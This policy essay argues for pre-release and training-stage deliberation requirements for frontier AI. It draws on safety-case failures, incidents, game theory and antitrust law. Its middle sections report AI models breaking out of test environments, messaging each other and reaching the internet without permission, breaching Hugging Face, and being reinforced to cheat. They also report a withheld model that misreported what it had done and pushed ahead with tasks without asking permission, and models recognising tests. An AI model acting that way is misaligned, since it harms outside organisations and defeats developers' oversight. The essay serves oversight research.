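In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. A few years earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet under a contract with the Ministry of Defence. The safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, the most likely cause of the fire, but it greatly underestimated that risk.

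Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years. They used the safety case to document this assumption when they should have been testing it. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't tell its customer how many there were at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on the work without checking it properly.

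This is strong evidence for the critics. The safety case had an author, an independent reviewer and a customer who had to accept it, but it made the aircraft no safer and may have made things worse by giving everyone involved a reason to stop looking for hazards. It should also worry anyone who hopes that safety cases will solve the problem for AI, as OpenAI's leaders seem to. A company that starts by assuming its model is safe can write an equally impressive document.

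Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger.

Challenger and Nimrod can help show how reviews fail, but not how often, because there is no public inquiry when a review prevents a launch.

### When reviews seem to matter

The four bodies of evidence are consistent with each other if reviews change decisions only under certain conditions. Four conditions seem especially important, and AI companies meet them unevenly.

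The first is timing. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court expected reviews to work because agencies would find problems before committing their resources. Thiokol's engineers gave their warning the night before the launch, and BAE Systems assessed an aircraft that had been in service for decades. OpenAI reviewed GPT-6 Astra for release after paying to train it, but early enough to block the most dangerous functions for most users.

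A review also needs an audience that can challenge it. The FDA's advisers vote in public, and critics of the ski resort could read the draft. Appointing an outsider isn't enough, because the Nimrod had an official independent reviewer who hardly looked. AI companies meet this condition better for their test results than for their reasons for a release. Outsiders helped produce the test results for Astra. The public rarely sees the reasons for a release, though the EU's AI Office receives them under the European code.

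Dissenters need protection, and their objections have to reach whoever makes the decision. After the Thiokol manager Allan McDonald told the commission about the engineers' warnings, the company demoted him and backed down only when members of Congress protested. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 improve on what McDonald had. But the law's quarterly reports to directors wouldn't have helped Thiokol's engineers, who had one evening to object.

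The last condition is that organisations face consequences for giving poor reasons. American courts could block a project over a bad impact statement. Agencies responded to that threat by writing much longer statements, so it did affect their behaviour, though not always for the better. A meat plant with a bad plan can be breaking the law. American law mostly penalises AI companies for breaking their own frameworks or misleading people, not for giving weak reasons, and the European Commission's wider powers are only a few months old.

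On this evidence, requiring only that a company hold a review would probably produce some extra safeguards and a few short delays, since these are small enough burdens for a company to accept. It would be much less likely to stop a flagship model that executives wanted to release. Also requiring a written case against release, which decision-makers must answer before the launch, would help with three of the four conditions and add little burden.

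### What is missing for AI

Daval and colleagues could study the FDA's committees because the agency publishes their votes. No AI company publishes anything similar, so outsiders can't tell whether a review led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or its executives had already decided to.

It will also be hard to tell whether the new laws change decisions. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in different states, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they usually release the same model in California, Texas and Europe. This leaves researchers with no obvious comparison group that isn't under the same duty.

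Companies could produce much better evidence with little extra work. Before each review, the people responsible for the release could record whether they intended to go ahead, when, and with what limits, and afterwards they could record the final decision. An auditor could then publish how many releases the company delayed, restricted or cancelled after a review, and how many went ahead over a written objection, without revealing anything about the models. If the intended and final decisions were identical across 30 releases, including those where reviewers raised serious objections, the critics would have a strong case. The records wouldn't show any influence reviewers had before the first one was made, so the company should make it before any reviewer has commented.

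Companies could run an experiment on minor updates, where the stakes are lower. They could randomly select some for an extra review by a person whose job is to argue against release, then check whether those updates were changed more often or caused fewer problems later than the rest. The results wouldn't show what happens when billions of dollars depend on the decision, but they would provide more evidence than anyone has now.

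## Whether a review at release comes too late

Most of the duties described so far begin when a company offers a model to the public. Release is a sensible time for a review, because the company has most of its evidence by then, and a dangerous model can do far more damage with millions of users than with a few hundred researchers. But a developer may train, test and use a model for months before releasing it. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so some critics want the duties to start earlier.

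### The breaches during testing

A release review would never have covered the model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI was testing how well the model could hack, with weaker safeguards than customers get. Many of the tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and agents that got stuck looked for answers outside the test environment.

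OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. By 4 July the agents' activity had taken down an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or what they meant, so staff repaired the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

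On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, The Free Press Journal noted. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the models had got into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Two leading companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, so the problem probably isn't limited to one careless team.

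### What a release review would and wouldn't have caught

Even if OpenAI had wanted to sell its research model, a release review might have missed the danger. The company later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer systems in these tests more than 100-fold. Reviewers who examined only the customer version could have judged it fairly safe while researchers kept running a much more dangerous one.

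A release review is better at catching faults that would hurt users. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But blocking a release doesn't stop a company from building on the withheld model, and OpenAI still hoped to train future models from the same base model.

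An earlier review might have prevented the July breach, probably best held just before OpenAI restarted the tests. A deliberation requirement then would have made a named person gather what staff already knew, including the observations from May, and write down why it was safe to resume. A hurried reviewer could still have missed the pattern. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch felt they had to prove the danger.

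OpenAI halted its most capable models again in September, after a research model briefly got limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training on 1 October and barred internet access for frontier training. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their findings are a good reason to let outsiders examine the safeguards before a restart.

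### Five possible triggers

A law could require a review at any of five points. A model often gets its first tools during training, before employees use it for ordinary work.

| Trigger | Evidence by then | Who could review it | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Results from earlier models and small trial runs; plans for security, monitoring and stopping the run | The company's safety and security staff; evaluators working inside the company | Idle computing power and a later date for every following step |
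| First access to tools or the internet | Attempts to break out of the test environment; early tests of the partly trained model | Security specialists from inside and outside | Training and tests that need tools have to wait |
| First internal use | Tests of the trained model, but little experience of it doing real work | The company's safety group, embedded evaluators and perhaps officials | Staff go without their best model, including for safety research |
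| Public release | All of the above, plus the record of internal use and attacks on the safeguards | Directors, outside testers, officials and lay members | Lost revenue; users wait for the benefits |
| Major update | The record of the approved version and a comparison with the new one | Whoever approved the original, with outside checks on a sample | Little for one update, but a great deal if every change needs a full review |

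The disruption an early delay causes depends heavily on how much work has to stop. Anthropic kept smaller research projects going when it postponed training its next flagship model, but OpenAI's August measures were more disruptive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they caused significant costs and delays, and many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

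OpenAI spent most of its delay rebuilding its security rather than deliberating. A company with strong safeguards in place before a run started would lose much less time to a review.

### How far current rules reach inside the company

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The federal FRONTIER Act would set a similar schedule. Officials could use these summaries to notice a risk growing over a year, but the summaries are too infrequent for officials to stop a dangerous test. The first unauthorised message at OpenAI came on 12 May and the break-in on 11 July, so the whole sequence could have happened between two summaries.

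Both texts also require a company's safety framework to cover decisions about internal use. SB 53 limits this to extensive use, while the bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any decision to use a model internally. The bill would also require the largest developers' outside assessors to examine internal use and report at least every six months. But it doesn't define internal use, so OpenAI could have argued that its research model was being tested rather than used. A law written after July should define internal use to include testing.

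The bill is stronger on reporting. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so a developer would probably have to report something like the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

The EU code requires its main report around the time a model goes on the market, but also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development. A research model that never goes on sale in Europe probably falls outside the AI Act's main duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. July's breach involved that risk, but OpenAI decides when the process applies to internal models.

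Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to apply long before a model's release, a position also taken in California's November recommendations. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal of 30 November would require a company to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either step. The company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

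The wait would give human researchers time to study a model before it shapes the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once the company has found it safe for internal use. The experiment is useful, but 14 days is far less than Amodei thinks the law should require. A company could also let the waiting period pass without deliberating and carry on as planned, so the law would need to require a written account of what the researchers found. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the whole proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

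### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI said that frontier training runs should have a safety case before they continue. The Indian Express reports that the company's guidelines also recommend thresholds that block progress if a model shows signs of recognising tests, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, so the guidelines do not yet bind the company to produce them.

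*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already discussed using safety cases for decisions about training and fine-tuning. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment in a given context. During training, that context is the developer's own network, so the developer has to argue that the model can't do serious harm from inside it.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is about to test an argument of this kind. It is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, and will have six people working within the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims Apollo will examine:

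- Training didn't give models an incentive to work against their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The July model shows how useful this could be. OpenAI found afterwards that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which counts against the first claim. Nobody had established that at the time, so a reviewer might have missed it. The fourth claim would have been much easier to check, because OpenAI's monitors weren't running on those tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

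The assessors can examine unfinished models and training data, which a reviewer at release might never see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

### Judging a model before anyone knows what it can do

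Critics of early review object that reviewers would have to judge a model before anyone knows what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives this objection some support. When OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks, failures appeared that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and later restored limited access. A committee that kept the model from all staff until it looked safe on the existing tests might have approved it without learning about the failures.

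Companies also test models for dangerous abilities to learn how strong the safeguards need to be, so they can't know this before testing. And researchers run many small experiments. If each one needed a hearing, research would slow down, and tired reviewers would probably start approving everything.

These are good objections to holding a full review early, but early reviewers don't have to predict everything a model will do. They can assume it will be at least as good as its predecessor at escaping a test environment, then ask whether the environment would contain it, whether anyone is watching, and who can stop the run. OpenAI already relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. Reviews can also change by stage, with a short containment check before a large run or the first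 use of tools, a longer one before internal use, and a full review at the end that includes a written case against release.

Small experiments could go ahead without a check unless they gave a highly capable model new access. Much of the evidence for a check would exist anyway, because company policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

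In a staged process, several early approvals could turn the final review into a formality. Each approval should therefore cover only the next stage, and the people reviewing the release should see every objection from the earlier checks.

The early checks also shouldn't apply only at a very high danger level. OpenAI's stricter rules for development at the Critical level didn't help in July, because the company hadn't yet classified any model as Critical. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare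 between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A capability limit would be a useful extra trigger, but it's too unreliable to replace the others.

### When an update should reopen the decision

Updates are the hardest case, because developers change their models constantly and most changes are harmless. Companies would put off useful fixes if every change needed a full review. But exempting all updates from full review would let a company get a cautious version approved and then make it less cautious.

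The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the company deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, since a company has to decide whether a change needs an assessment to know whether the rule applies. Because the definition concerns changes in deployment, it also isn't clear whether it covers a model that has been trained further but has the same features. Officials would have 180 days to write better criteria. SB 53 also covers substantially modified models, but lets each large developer explain in its framework how it identifies them.

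The EU's approach is more specific. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs updating.

A simpler rule would be based on computing power. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an early commentary, describes how OpenAI's first framework called for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. This rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it misses changes that use little computing power. The ChatGPT set-up made attacks far less likely, so removing a few instructions could matter more than weeks of extra training. Version numbers don't help much either, since the small step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 produced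 a model that OpenAI considered too unreliable to release.

A workable law could reopen the decision when a company:

- gives the model new tools, wider access to other systems or a much larger group of users
- publishes its weights or weakens a safeguard
- finds that it does worse by a preset margin on a fixed set of safety tests
- learns that a condition behind the original approval no longer holds.

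Each update should be compared with the last version that had a full review, not with the previous update. Otherwise a company could make a model a little less safe twenty times without ever passing the margin that triggers a new review. Since models may recognise the tests, the law should also require a new review after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if the scores haven't changed. A company should be able to install urgent security fixes immediately and explain them to its reviewers within a few days, as long as the fixes don't also give the model new abilities.

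## Whether competing firms can be held to the same duty

A company that reviews its models carefully will sometimes release them later than a rival that doesn't. If customers then move to the rival, the careful company has a reason to hurry its next review. A law could remove that reason by requiring every competitor to hold a review, but only if a company loses more by skipping the review than it gains.

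### Two companies and a month's delay

Suppose two companies finish similar models on the same day, and a proper review takes a month. The table shows what one company earns from its model over the next year, minus the losses it expects from accidents. The figures are illustrative.

| | Rival holds the review | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds the review | $1,000 million | $600 million |
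| Company skips it | $1,200 million | $800 million |

A company earns $200 million more by skipping the review, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and earn $800 million each, though each would have earned $1 billion if both had held it. This can happen without either company being reckless. Executives at both may think the review is well worth a month's delay, as long as their rival also waits.

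An expected penalty of more than $200 million would make both companies hold the review, and both would be richer as a result. This is an innocent explanation for why AI companies ask to be regulated, which has puzzled politicians. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that the vice-president felt "a little bit weird" about these requests and compared them to a Trojan horse. He could still be right, because a company can want a rule both to restrain its rivals and to burden them.

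With different numbers, the companies might not need a penalty. Suppose a company that skipped the review while its rival held one earned only $900 million, perhaps because customers distrusted it. It would do better to hold the review if it was confident that its rival would too. Outside evaluators could give it that confidence by confirming that each company had held its review. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute call this situation "Trust" in their model of two-player races, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes. Both players want to pause, but each fears that the other won't.

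David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thinks AI companies already have a financial reason to be careful. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that they could slow down without anyone's permission. If he's right, skipping a review might add more than $200 million to a company's expected losses, and even a selfish company would hold the review. This is plausible for harms a company can afford to pay for, but much less so for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns and victims may struggle to prove which model hurt them.

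### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if p × F > G. Here p is the probability that the authorities catch the company and make it pay, F is the fine, and G is the gain from skipping the review.

SB 53 allows California to seek up to $1 million per violation. Even if the state caught every offender, it would have to prove more than 200 violations by a firm for the penalties to outweigh a gain of $200 million, and one skipped review might count as only one violation.

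The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. If its turnover for a year were $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. A fine of that size would deter a company that stood to gain $200 million from breaking the rules if the chance of being fined were more than one in three.

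| Assumed gain from skipping the review | Violations California would have to prove, with certain detection | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | More than 50 | More than 8% |
| $200 million | More than 200 | More than 33% |
| $1 billion | More than 1,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |

These figures overstate the deterrent because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine and often take years to impose any. But they also leave out the deterrent effect of bad publicity, lawsuits and resignations. OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since 2025, so the EU's maximum would now be higher, but the gain from an early release probably grows with revenue too. A fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. The $1 million penalty in SB 53 was less than half an hour's revenue for OpenAI even at the 2025 rate.

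A daily fine that runs until the company holds the missing review might work better. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that set penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that refused to hold the review would lose its $200 million gain after 200 days.

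Legislators can also make detection more likely, which may be easier than raising fines. If companies had to file the record of a review before releasing a model, officials would notice a missing record immediately. They would still need auditors and whistleblowers to detect sham reviews.

Regulators could also take away the head start a company gains by skipping a review. If a company skips a four-week review and has a one in three chance of getting caught, having to withdraw the model for more than 12 weeks would make its expected loss larger than its gain, assuming every week of sales is worth the same. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model, and that power may deter companies more than its fines do.

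### When an agreement to wait is illegal

The two companies could also promise each other to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' motives. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

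An agreement not to release any new model before March could easily look like a limit on output, and safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the society couldn't justify its rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

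Other forms of cooperation are much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts sharing technical information about flaws and attacks, which federal agencies approved of for cybersecurity in 2014, with coordinating release dates or the pace of research. An agreement that each company would hold its own review and answer written objections falls between the two. It would be easier to defend if each company still chose its own release date, though a company could then rush its review to release first.

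In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some useful forms of coordination would "require government support", and suggested antitrust waivers in a footnote. OpenAI disagreed that it needed a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four consumers filed a lawsuit on 18 September alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want three times their losses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' endorsements as acceptance, and his request for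 a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Endorsing an essay may not amount to making an agreement, and the plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed similar claims against Google because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without the alleged conduct. AI subscribers would likewise have to show what better models they would have had. Even so, a lawyer advising an AI company would probably tell it to stop talking about dates.

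Officials mostly don't want to grant an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), two critics of corporate power, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

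Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the division in September, was more open, saying that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for one. He was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI.

Most of the experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also favoured guidance as the remedy. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. These would help, especially because in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers.

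Congress may pass a narrow exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their data. According to a source, the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. It would make reviews better informed but wouldn't let companies agree on a delay.

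Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on release dates, but not to a statute. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for legislation.

### Companies below the thresholds

A duty that covers only today's leading developers gives an advantage to the companies that come after them. American laws mostly rely on two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and a company below either one could still produce a dangerous model.

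The computing threshold misses companies that train efficiently. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the EU's.

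The revenue threshold misses companies with investors but few customers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company like this could build a very capable model before most of the duties in SB 53 applied to it. The June federal draft used the previous calendar year's revenue, so even a start-up whose revenue rose suddenly would have stayed below the threshold until the next year.

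Supporters of a revenue threshold worry about crushing small competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and help Anthropic. A licence that takes a year to obtain could do that, but a duty to hold a meeting and write down reasons would not. Performing 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with that much to spend on training can afford to have five people spend a week reading the test results and arguing about them.

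A legislature could therefore drop the revenue threshold for the deliberation requirement and keep it for expensive duties such as annual audits. To include developers who train efficiently, it could also cover any model that reaches a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, however much computing power was used to train it. As training becomes cheaper, more companies would build models that reach that score, and each would have to hold a review. That seems right, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous when better models exist.

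Competitors also need reviewers they can trust. The American Conservative points out that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator for the industry, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival of Anthropic could reasonably ask for a different evaluator, even though these ties don't show that METR's findings are biased. If a state assigns evaluators, it should let a company object to one with close ties to a competitor.

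### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. OpenAI can switch Astra off if it finds a serious fault, but a company that has published its model's weights can only ask people to stop using them. A user with modest skills can also often remove the model's safeguards with further training.

Penalties also work badly against developers that give their models away. A fine based on turnover may not worry them, although the EU can fine any developer up to €15 million. So the review before publication is unusually important. Reviewers should assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards, and look mainly at what it can do without them.

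Supporters of open models also have a good case. Researchers can examine an open model freely, small companies can build on it without paying a competitor, and nobody can cut off their access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that safety rules will work as if the makers of expensive drugs had designed the approval process for cheap generics. A ban on open weights for models above a certain size would invite that suspicion. A deliberation requirement wouldn't ban them, and reviewers could count the benefits of openness in favour of publication.

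They could also approve publication in stages. A developer might sell access to the model for six months while keeping the weights private, then publish them if nothing alarming had happened. This would give defenders time to prepare and give reviewers much better evidence than tests alone.

Models can become much more dangerous over a series of releases that each look harmless beside the last. This can happen when developers justify publishing a new model with the common argument that it adds little danger because a similar one is already available. Reviewers should ask what the new model would add to everything a criminal could already use, and also whether the previous release was a mistake.

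Websites that host model weights, such as Hugging Face, could help enforce the duty by asking for a signed record of the review before accepting a very capable model. A determined developer could still share the files directly, so this would mainly catch careless companies.

### Developers in other countries

A government can regulate foreign developers that sell in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its offices are. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more by leaving than by paying a 3% fine, so it has a strong reason to comply.

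Some firms still withhold products from a regulated market. In 2024 Meta chose not to release an image-processing version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Other firms deny that the rules apply to them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law didn't cover it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

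The United States also has leverage through exports, since Chinese developers want American chips. It could in principle make some sales conditional on a safety review, but it has mostly used its controls to slow China's progress, and not very consistently. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. It acted only in November against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

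Controls on chips may not make a developer more careful. In the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a player that is behind may sprint while the leader pauses. A greater fear of catastrophe stops it from sprinting, but a shortage of chips does not. On that view, showing Chinese officials exactly what happened at Hugging Face could do more for safety than another export rule. A simple model can't establish this, but sharing the evidence would take little effort.

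After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and plans for further talks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed both but wants to keep American export controls. Neither the American nor the Chinese government favours a slowdown. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and China dismissed the companies' warnings as fearmongering.

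Compliance with a treaty requiring deliberation would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away, but not those underground. Governments could not observe from abroad whether a company had deliberated seriously before releasing a model, so each would have to check its own companies and show the other some of the records. China's regulators already review chatbots before public release, so they could add a question about catastrophic risk without building a new system, but they might not share an honest answer.

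### Federal law and state law

Companies in the same country can also face different duties where state laws differ. The tech industry wants preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, because following one rule is cheaper than following fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) warns that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

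Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so states could keep their laws if they were willing to go to court and risk losing the money.

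The administration also lobbied against new bills. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator and won the primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on this bill didn't stop his party's voters from choosing him.

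Congress is now debating what kind of preemption to adopt. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the federal standards from a floor into a ceiling, because states couldn't respond to new dangers. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That might have stopped a state from requiring written answers to objections, even though the bill didn't provide for a review of every release.

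On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set minimum federal protections in every state and leave stricter state laws in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

A floor is much better for a deliberation requirement, and the industry's complaint about cost is fairly weak. A company normally releases the same model across the country, so it can hold one review that satisfies the strictest state and meet the shortest deadline for incident reports. States would cause serious trouble only if their rules conflicted or if each insisted on its own reviewers. A federal law could prevent this by requiring states to accept a review held elsewhere if it met their standards.

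### Whether anyone should go first

Waiting for a law that binds everyone could take years, so a careful company or state has to decide whether to act alone.

The case against a company holding a review alone is that it would earn less, $600 million instead of $800 million in the two-company example. It may also lose influence to less careful rivals, and this risk is the best defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause.

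But Amodei argues that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this, because it justifies building the technology he warns about. He concedes that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

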